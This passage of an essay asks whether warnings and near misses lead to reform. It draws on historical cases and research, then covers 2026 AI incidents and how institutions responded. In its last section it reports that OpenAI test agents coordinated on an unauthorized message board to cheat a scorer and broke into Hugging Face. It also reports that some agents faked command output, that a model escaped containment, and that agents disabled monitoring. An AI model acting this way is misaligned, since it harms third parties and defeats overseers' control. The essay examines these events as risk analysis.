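People still disagree about why the Y2K bug caused so few serious problems. Some think the danger was exaggerated, and point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less to prepare and had few serious problems. Defenders of the repairs answer that those countries relied less on computers, and that many used software American companies had already corrected. Engineers also found faults during testing that would have stopped important systems. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, credits programmers for the quiet outcome.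 It suggests that consultants had expected a disaster because clients only called them in to rescue failing projects.

Both sides are probably partly right. Programmers removed some faults that would have done real damage. Companies also paid for many repairs that made little difference, because a manager risked much more by doing too little than by doing too much. Nobody can say how bad the failures would otherwise have been, because few important systems went unrepaired. The case is therefore hard to use in the AI debate, since Ann, the optimist in the first section who relies on correction, could call it a success for institutions, while David, who doubts that danger will arise at all, could call it a false alarm.

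An essay from the Social Science Research Council calls the habit of laughing at the problem in hindsight regrettable, and treats the problem as an opportunity to ask what risks societies accept when they rely on computers. The habit could also do practical harm. If AI companies took expensive precautions and nothing went wrong, many people would conclude that the precautions had been unnecessary.

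### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for thirteen days the two countries were close to war. The people who recognized the danger also had the power to act. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had both experienced the crisis directly, including waiting hours for each other's messages.

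In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which was cheap and disadvantaged neither side. In August, together with Britain, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Negotiations for the test ban had started in 1958, largely in response to public fear of radioactive fallout, so it was a less sudden change than it looks.

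Neither measure removed the main danger, that two hostile powers could destroy each other within hours. The two powers kept testing underground, partly because they could not agree on inspections. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons more than doubled, to about 70,000 in 1986. Later treaties slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and limited some types of missile.

The near misses continued, and a hotline is of limited use when leaders believe they have only minutes to decide. In 1979, American officers saw signs of a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered a live warning system. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report a false alarm.

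The absence of nuclear war is weaker evidence of success than it may seem. Even if the risk had been 1% in every year since 1963, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would still have been about 53%.

### SARS and MERS

SARS, a coronavirus disease, spread from southern China in 2003 and killed 774 people before health workers contained it. Taiwan had one of the worst outbreaks. The authorities sealed off a Taipei hospital with about a thousand people inside, and infections kept spreading among them. In 2004 Taiwan set up a national command center for epidemics.

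South Korea had only a few SARS cases. Its own warning came in 2015, when a traveler brought home MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, and 38 people died. The government at first refused to name the affected hospitals, which caused widespread anger. Within about a year, it had broader powers to trace people's contacts and a way to approve new tests quickly in an emergency.

Taiwan and South Korea moved early against COVID-19. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, and South Korea approved its first commercial test about two weeks after its first case. By the end of 2020, the disease had killed fewer than one person per million in Taiwan and about 18 per million in South Korea, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States and Britain.

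The United States and Britain also knew about SARS and MERS and had detailed pandemic plans. In 2019 an international index ranked them as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic. Taiwan and South Korea may have acted differently because their officials had already seen their own plans fail and the public remembered those failures.

But experience with SARS was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good response to COVID-19. New Zealand had almost no SARS cases and did very well in 2020, helped by being a remote island nation that could close its borders. Canada lost 44 people to SARS and founded a national public health agency in response, but it later let many of its emergency masks expire. By the end of 2020, COVID-19 had killed more than 400 Canadians per million. Taiwan succeeded mainly in delaying the virus, and most of its deaths came in 2022, although vaccines were available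 by then.

International reform was slower and weaker. Countries gave the World Health Organization more authority after SARS. Following COVID-19, they took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which they adopted in 2025 without US participation or any means of enforcement.

### Challenger and Columbia

Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Engineers first found damage to a seal after a flight in 1981, and more after later flights. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned in a memo that a failure could kill the crew. The company began work on a better joint, but NASA kept flying with the old one.

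On the evening of January 27, 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching the shuttle Challenger the next day, because cold weather would stiffen the seals. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. A seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

Earlier flights had revealed the danger, and the right people had recognized it. The correction failed because those who could have stopped the launch were reassured by the shuttle's safe return from those flights. When gas burned partly through a seal without destroying the shuttle, they took this as evidence of a safety margin, although the design did not allow for any burning. NASA was also under pressure to fly more often.

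After the 1986 Challenger accident, NASA grounded the shuttles for more than two and a half years, redesigned the booster joint that had failed and created a new safety office. The joint never caused another loss. The organizational changes weakened as budgets shrank, experienced safety staff left and the pressure to keep to a schedule returned.

The second danger was insulating foam, which broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and could strike the spacecraft. Foam had broken off since the first flight in 1981, and investigators later found evidence of it on more than 80% of the flights with usable pictures. In October 2002 a large piece dented a booster, but managers let flights continue. In January 2003 another piece hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the crew was in orbit, but managers decided the pictures were unnecessary.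 Columbia broke apart on its return on February 1, killing all seven aboard.

The investigators concluded that NASA had again come to accept a defect because it had not yet caused a disaster. A repair can last as long as the part does, but people have to choose caution again every time they are behind schedule.

### How AI compares

The table counts each lag from a clear early warning to the first major action that dealt with it.

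| Case | Warning and action | Lag in years | Was it enough? | What AI shares | What AI lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1974 theory; 1987 treaty | 13 (2 from the discovery of the hole) | Yes, once countries had strengthened the treaty | Few major producers | Affordable substitutes; slow-moving harm |
| Thalidomide | 1961 link to birth defects; 1962 US law | 1 | Largely | Companies that could test products before release | Harm that is usually easy to see and trace |
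| Year 2000 problem | 1978 warning to a manager; 1998 US council | 20 | Yes, or the danger was small | Faults in software that essential services use | A known date and a known fix |
| Cuban missile crisis | 1962 crisis; 1963 hotline and test ban | Under 1 | Only partly | Rivalry between major powers | Leaders who have lived through a comparable near miss |
| SARS and MERS | 2003 and 2015 outbreaks; reforms in Taiwan and South Korea | About 1 for each | In 2020, yes | Danger that crosses borders | Long experience of similar outbreaks |
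| Space shuttle | Seal and foam damage from 1981; redesigns for the flights of 1988 and 2005 | 7 and 24 | No, both came after a crew had died | Schedule pressure; many faults that do no harm | Parts that engineers understand well |

In these cases, the lag between warning and response does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The response to the missile crisis was among the fastest but left most of the danger in place, while the Year 2000 repairs began very late and still finished in time. The lag has to be judged against the time available, and nobody knows how much time is available for AI.

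In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA after the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could work out the probable causes, and six of the seven missions that later set out to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI system misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but don't know that mercury is the poison.

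The contrast fairly describes how well people understand the two technologies. But the shuttle accidents show that understanding a fault is not enough to prevent an accident, and governments can sometimes act without full understanding. They agreed to restrict CFCs under the ozone treaty while scientists were still debating what caused the ozone hole. They could also restrict AI systems that nobody fully understood, if they were willing to accept the drawbacks.

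The comparison with ozone is weakest on that cost. DuPont gave up a product that earned it little and expected to do better with the replacements, whereas an AI company's most capable system is usually the one it hopes will earn the most. Maxwell and Briscoe do suggest that regulation could find support within an industry through coalitions of "the green and the greedy". A developer better than its rivals at making systems safe might welcome strict rules that the others would struggle to meet.

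Some people who compare AI with ozone depletion also find hope in how few companies build the most advanced AI systems, while others regard ozone as an exceptionally easy problem. Having few producers makes it easier to know whom to regulate, but it did not stop European companies from taking over sales that American companies gave up under an early US ban. The same could happen if only one country restrained its AI developers. The ban still helped, because it gave DuPont a reason to want the same rules for everyone.

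The columnist Peggy Noonan has compared AI with the Year 2000 problem, but she thinks the AI crisis is real. Bryan (2026) points out in the blog post *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* that programmers knew how to correct the dates and when they had to finish, and that nobody wanted the bug. Millions of people, by contrast, are trying to make AI more powerful and independent. The Year 2000 repairs are a better precedent for someone who expects AI's problems to be easy to fix once noticed than for someone who thinks alignment still needs a scientific breakthrough.

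Visible harm also makes people more likely to act on a warning, but they may act against the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems have already lied and tried to escape in tests, and that the world mostly ignored this because the settings were contrived and no damage was done. They add that a frightening event may prompt action against something else, as when the United States responded to the September 11 attacks by overthrowing the largely unrelated government of Iraq. AI Impacts lists a similar case, in which European opposition to genetically modified crops rose after an outbreak of mad cow disease, although the disease had little to do with the crops. Chatham House is more hopeful about crises. After studying earlier ones, it concludes that ending the deadlock over global AI governance will probably require a significant disruption.

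Most of the successful corrections also took more than one attempt. Countries strengthened the ozone treaty twice within five years, the drug law of 1962 built on the one from 1938, and South Korea handled MERS badly before it handled COVID-19 well. Each time, those who had made the mistakes survived and could correct them. Shah is optimistic about AI because he expects its early failures to be survivable too, while Yudkowsky and Soares think the first failure by a superintelligent system would leave no chance to try again.

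## Research on when warnings and near misses lead to reform

Researchers can avoid relying on hand-picked cases by counting every accident in an industry, or by giving many people the same warning and seeing what they do.

### How people respond to a lucky escape

A near miss shows that a disaster could happen, but also that this time it didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested which of these facts has more influence on how people judge a manager. They asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional project manager whose mission ended in success, failure or a near miss. In the near miss, only luck saved the spacecraft from a flaw that the manager hadn't investigated. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure.

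In later experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. A near miss can justify some reassurance. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a flaw destroys 10% or 50% of the spacecraft that have it. If one spacecraft with the flaw survives, the engineer's estimate of the danger should fall from 30% to about 24%. But Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer after a near miss without necessarily thinking failure was less likely.

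In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found the same pattern in decisions about flood insurance and evacuation. According to a summary on Newswise, specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters bought less insurance after a near miss, just as members of the public did.

How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people became less careful if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more careful if they saw it as one that almost happened. This held for hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found in a further experiment that people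 were less likely to protect themselves if they had been told about an earlier hurricane that narrowly missed and did no harm than if they had heard nothing about an earlier storm.

The wording of a report on an AI incident could matter in the same way. Suppose an AI agent tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails only because the server is full. The company could truthfully report either that nothing left its network or that only the full server stopped the agent. If people respond as they did to the hurricane, the first report would leave them less cautious than no report.

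Most of these experiments asked about imaginary situations, and people may behave differently in real ones. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after people there had evacuated. The unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on their decisions about whether to leave when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

Near misses can also make people slightly more careful. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students repeatedly chose a house in one of three simulated villages, two of them prone to disasters. The students, who knew the odds throughout, earned points worth a little money and lost many of them if a disaster struck their house.

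| What the disaster struck | Rise in moves to another house: rare, large disasters | Rise: frequent, small disasters |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own house | 53 points | 45 points |
| Only neighbors' houses (a near miss) | 14 points | 8 points |

The rises are in percentage points. A disaster in another village had no clear effect. The students could see the damage next door, which may be why a near miss did not reassure them, but it still moved far fewer of them than a direct hit. Even direct hits often had little lasting effect. Of the 261 students whose houses disaster struck at least three times, only about a fifth moved to the safe village after any given disaster. (Staying was not always foolish, since for half of the experiment the safe village paid no more on average.)

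### What airlines, railroads and coal mines learned

Companies might do better than individuals, because they can investigate accidents and change their procedures. Airlines have become safer. American Airlines, for instance, had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86. But better technology and stricter regulation could have produced much of this improvement even if airlines had learned nothing from their own mistakes.

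In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) studied what 310 US airlines learned from 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and calculated how varied each airline's recent causes had been. The average airline had about four events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each past event was associated with 0.88 fewer later events per 100,000 departures. The same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer.

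Having had more events helped much less. Haunschild and Sullivan estimate that one standard deviation more events was associated with a later rate only about 0.2 lower. They suggest that an airline can keep blaming the pilot when its accidents are similar, but has to look for deeper causes when they vary. An executive told them about a pilot who took off without removing ice from the plane and a maintenance crew that, within the same year, forgot to replace some engine covers. The two mistakes looked unrelated until the airline realized that its emphasis on leaving on time had made everyone hurry.

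Varied causes mainly benefited airlines that flew only a few types of aircraft. More complex airlines learned more from other companies' experience and from general improvements in technology. The study offers some support for Shah's hope that AI researchers will look for underlying causes, if the failures are varied enough to make a simple patch look inadequate.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, analyzed data from 1990 to 2007. They found that airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after other near misses. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from a near miss when it belonged to a recognized category that had already caused accidents.

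That is discouraging for a new technology, whose most important failures may not fit any existing category. Even a familiar practice can seem safe until it causes an accident. In March 2000, a Southwest Airlines flight landed steeply and fast at Burbank, California, ran off a short runway and stopped near a gas station. This way of landing had worked before, so nobody had treated it as a problem.

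Better data would not always help people interpret near misses. In one month, aircraft on the ground at Atlanta's main airport came within three seconds of a possible collision 21 times, compared with five times at Memphis. But Atlanta had far more traffic, so its rate was only about a quarter of Memphis's. No aircraft collided on the taxiways at either airport, and no one can tell from the counts alone whether the people in charge were taking chances or were skilled at moving aircraft close together.

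In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) studied the accident costs of large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. They found that when a railroad's accident rate was far from its target, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. In *My Accident or Yours*, Dahlin and Baum list four ways for a company to learn from failure: analyzing its own accidents, copying how others responded to theirs, adopting the recommendations of outside investigators, and obeying new regulations based on wider accident patterns. The last two require independent investigators, and it takes time to set up an agency and train its staff.

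The largest effect comes from coal mining. *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (Madsen, 2009) used federal records of 938 fatal accidents in a sample of 20,864 US mines between 1983 and 2006. According to BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident made another one at the same mine about 85% less likely over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. Madsen suspected that this happened because workers who remembered the accident left, since annual turnover was 37%. If every worker was equally likely to leave, only about 10% of those present at the accident would still have worked there five years later.

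The 85% figure probably depends on a small number of accidents. The average mine had a fatal accident once every 250 years, so at that rate we would expect a total of only seven or eight repeats within two years of the 938 accidents. The real number would be higher because large mines have accidents more often, but the estimate is still less certain than the sample size suggests.

A fatal accident at one mine also made another at any other US mine about 2.5% to 3% less likely. There were nearly 40 fatal accidents a year, so this amounts to about one fewer each year across the country. The 85% reduction at the original mine prevented far fewer, because another accident there was unlikely anyway. The effect on other mines grew stronger three or four years after the accident, probably because new regulations had come into force. Regulation seems to have spread the lesson well, though a delay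 that long could be too long for AI.

### When disasters change laws

Disasters attract politicians' attention, but a law also needs a proposal and enough support. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years while hardly anyone else is interested. A disaster or an election then opens what Kingdon called a policy window, during which somebody can present the proposal as the answer to the problem. The book draws on 247 interviews with people involved in US health and transportation policy.

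Windows usually close quickly, because the public loses interest or politicians feel they have done enough. Someone who starts drafting a bill after a disaster may therefore be too late, whereas Kefauver already had his drug bill when the thalidomide scandal broke. Kingdon's account is harder to use for prediction. If a law passes, we can say a window was open, but if none passes, it is often unclear whether the window was closed or people failed to use it.

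Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares more systematically how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected debate in Congress. Events advanced reform most when an organized group had a solution ready. Earthquake scientists and engineers were such a group and used each large earthquake to argue for better research and safer buildings. Hurricanes did at least as much damage, but no comparable group was campaigning for prevention, so Congress mostly discussed relief afterward.

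Organized groups were active on both sides of the debate over oil spills. Congress had argued about liability for spills for about 15 years before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, and it passed a major law the following year. Pictures of oil-covered birds made it difficult for the industry to argue that the spill had done little harm. The significance of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was easier to dispute. Opponents of nuclear power said it proved the plants were unsafe, while supporters could answer that the containment building had held and nobody had died. In effect, they disagreed about whether to see the accident as a disaster that almost happened or as one that didn't happen, the distinction that mattered in Tinsley and colleagues' experiments.

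AI policy is closer to earthquake policy than to hurricane policy because it has organized groups concerned about safety. But earthquake specialists largely agreed on what to do, and no industry profited from earthquakes. The oil industry is a closer comparison, and reform there required both a detailed proposal and highly visible damage.

Elections give politicians more reason to fund disaster relief than preparedness. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with US presidential election results by county in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness.

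If the estimate is right, moving $100 million from relief to preparedness would prevent about $1.5 billion of damage but would probably lose the president's party votes. The figure of $15 of damage prevented per dollar is an average over many kinds of project, and it is weak evidence of what AI safety measures would achieve. The voting result is more relevant, because a government that prevents an AI disaster will also find it hard to show voters what it prevented. However, politicians sometimes fund prevention, particularly soon after a disaster, when voters are still thinking about it.

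### What the historical record leaves out

The historical record makes societies look worse at responding to warnings than they are, because a prevented disaster leaves little evidence. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings, of which 100 are about real dangers. People deal with 60 of these dangers in time and ignore 40. The 60 prevented disasters look much like the 900 false alarms, as the dispute over whether the Year 2000 problem was a real danger shows. The other 40 dangers lead to disasters and public inquiries, in which investigators find that somebody had given a warning. A historian who studied only disasters would conclude that people ignore every warning, although they acted on 60% of the warnings about real dangers.

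Someone who started with famous reforms would overestimate how often warnings lead to reform, since those are cases where people eventually acted. Schubert's sleepwalk bias may lead people to underestimate it, because we easily picture others doing nothing.

Hindsight also makes old warnings look clearer than they were. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle's seals were right, but NASA was receiving reports of many other faults, most of which never caused a disaster. An article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, points out that most people see near misses as false alarms until something bad happens. We can't fairly judge people for ignoring a warning unless we know how many equally alarming warnings they had received that came to nothing.

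The industry studies reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. Government agencies recorded accidents whether or not they became famous, but Haunschild and Sullivan still could not calculate the variety of past causes in 929 of their 2,710 yearly observations, because the airline had had no accidents or incidents in the previous three years. They used a statistical correction for the missing cases. Some of those airlines may have been lucky and others especially good at prevention.

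Researchers cannot recover the records of a civilization that destroyed itself, whatever correction they apply. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this gap an "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name. If 1,000 civilizations each developed a dangerous technology, and it caused a catastrophe in 500 of them that only 50 survived, 550 civilizations would still have historians. About 9% of those 550 would have a catastrophe in their past, although the true risk was 50%.

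Researchers disagree about whether this should change anyone's estimate. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the gap does not bias estimates of risk in the way others have claimed. Survivors are more likely to come from civilizations that faced little danger, so a long history without catastrophe is still some evidence of safety. But it is poor evidence of how well people respond to warnings, since a civilization can also survive because its technology was never very dangerous.

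### Learning without a second try

Warnings tend to lead to reform when people can see how close they came to disaster and recognize the kind of failure that caused it. Independent investigators help other companies learn the lesson, and an organized group with an affordable proposal can get that lesson written into law. Somebody also has to preserve the lesson after the people who learned it have left. Governments can prepare for some of this with AI by appointing investigators and drafting laws in advance, but they cannot ensure that a dangerous system will fail in a way that people recognize.

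Most of the evidence comes from industries that could continue after many accidents. The same pace of learning would be much less impressive if the first accident left no chance to recover. American Airlines' accident rate fell by about 85% in 25 years. If the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI began at 10% a year and fell at that pace, the chance of a catastrophe during those 25 years would be about 70%. If the risk began at 1% a year, the chance would be about 11%.

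Shah's optimism depends instead on people learning from smaller failures. The coal-mining study is a rough test of this, because Madsen also measured whether minor accidents helped mines prevent fatal ones. A minor accident made a fatal accident at the same mine only 7% less likely, and the effect disappeared after a year.

Ann, the optimist in the first section, thinks correction has a 99.5% chance of succeeding. If each lesson removed 85% of the remaining danger and nobody forgot it, three lessons would be enough to justify her confidence, compared with 73 if each removed 7%.

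Mines are an imperfect guide to AI. Many minor mining injuries have little to do with what kills miners, but an early AI failure might reveal more about later ones. Researchers could learn a good deal about systems that lie well by studying one that lies clumsily to its testers. Early AI failures could also reveal less than minor mining injuries do, because AI systems, unlike mines, might get better at hiding their faults as they become more dangerous.

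## How institutions responded to AI incidents from 2023 to 2026

Airlines and coal mines have had decades of accidents to learn from, while AI has a much shorter record. The first AI event to draw a broad political response was a product launch, OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, had signed an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. No leading developer stopped, but in October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, and in November the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety.

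The European Union followed with a law, the AI Act, in 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The concerned forecaster who lowered their estimate in 2023 because they expected meaningful rules in both the United States and Europe would have been right about the American rules for less than 15 months. However, GPT-4 had done no great harm, so the reaction to it mostly showed how people respond to the prospect of danger, whereas in July 2026 they faced an actual attack.

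### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit security flaws. It had left out many of the safeguards it applies to released products because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and offline, and nobody told them to attack another company.

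METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 joined the attack, most often to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within four hours, the agents had discovered how to get the right answers, but they mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

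The harm was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customers' models or data. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

This was a warning shot of the kind Shah had predicted. It was also unusually easy to study, because the agents wrote out their reasoning. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorized, but continued anyway. A second held off running code on the company's systems until another agent posted "GO". Some called the attack unethical and refused to take part.

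Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they did look for ways to hide their cheating from the scorer. In more than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had faked the output of a command, but the fakes the investigators saw were all obvious experiments. A system that set out to conceal an attack from its developers would leave a less helpful record, so the incident does not settle Carlsmith's concern that warnings will become rarer as systems become more capable.

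### Who noticed, and when

People were slow to recognize the danger. OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the activity to agents that were using the board to move through the network, and decided the test did not need to stop.

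In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team rebuilt the service, which erased the agents' message board, but the people in charge did not know the board had existed. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents had set up another board. This closely resembles the second kind of failure in the five-step chain, where engineers who have seen many odd bugs log a serious one along with the rest.

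Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Its security team stopped the attack and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, which Fortune (2026) lists among the main points of the company's technical report. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its investigators found the connection to Hugging Face the next day. The response time depends on when the count starts. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in within about five days, but OpenAI took nearly eight weeks if the count starts in late May.

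OpenAI already had software that might have helped. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and most of the company's internal coding agents, but not in these tests, because OpenAI considered other work riskier. OpenAI later calculated that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may slightly overstate how well the software would have worked at the time, since OpenAI had been improving its monitoring. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test after the alert on June 27.

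### Two pauses and a shelved model

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted quickly. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the main model behind the attack, a research prototype it had never intended to release. The company also stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume.

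On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company had also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which its more capable models used tools, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that being monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, the company now expects them to pause the activity. On August 26, OpenAI described the break-in as a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

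These measures did not prevent the next release. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a new model, Astra, as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards and had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 11. That day, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that chief executive Sam Altman had talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. Meanwhile, demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

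On September 20, another research model escaped from a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. During that pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

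Shelving the model is probably the best evidence in OpenAI's favor, since the company gave up a product because of its own tests rather than an accident. But research models were responsible for both the break-in and the September escape, and holding back a release doesn't protect against a system that is dangerous during training or testing.

### Causes and patches

Shah and some of his colleagues disagreed about whether developers would fix the cause of a failure or only patch the symptom. OpenAI did look for causes, and concluded that the agents had kept trying riskier methods because they had no acceptable way to give up. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which may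 have taught them to cheat.

The company says it now rewards models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible, and trains them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them. These changes are meant to remove the causes of the agents' escape attempts, whereas better isolation would only have made escape harder.

Outsiders cannot yet say whether OpenAI's response worked. The three investigators spent six days at the company, and their agreement with it covered only the agents' behavior in the attack, not the effectiveness of its safeguards or planned fixes. Nearly all of their data came from July 7 to 13, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and were still breaking into OpenAI's systems after July 13. The Decoder reports that METR has since urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent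 researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones, or at least review the companies' findings. Aviation already works roughly this way, and research on accidents suggests that independent investigators help the rest of an industry learn.

The early results were not encouraging. The September escape came less than five weeks after OpenAI described its stronger isolation. Monitoring was one of the three safeguards on which OpenAI had based its response to the break-in. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

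OpenAI responded with stricter rules. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. The paper admitted that OpenAI could not yet make such documentation as rigorous as that in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

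A faster kill switch is a sensible response to one that failed, but it would have made little difference to the July break-in, where the delay came before anyone gave an order. The on-call staff had seen the message board 22 days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led the company to stop the tests. The 30-minute rule is more relevant to that kind of delay, though its value depends on whether staff follow it when an alert looks like a nuisance.

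### What legislators, regulators and courts did

Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as an example. Among other things, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and California's sent one in September.

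California sued OpenAI on November 16. California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public. Xinhua reports a more specific allegation that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is true, anyone who judged the company's record from its public statements had seen about a third of the incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified.

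California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation per defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, though, and California is also seeking the profits from the alleged violations and orders that would require OpenAI to change its practices. If the state wins, those orders could matter much more than the penalties.

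The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had confirmed subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and change how it designs its models.

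| Response | Date in 2026 | Days after OpenAI's admission | Can anyone outside OpenAI enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
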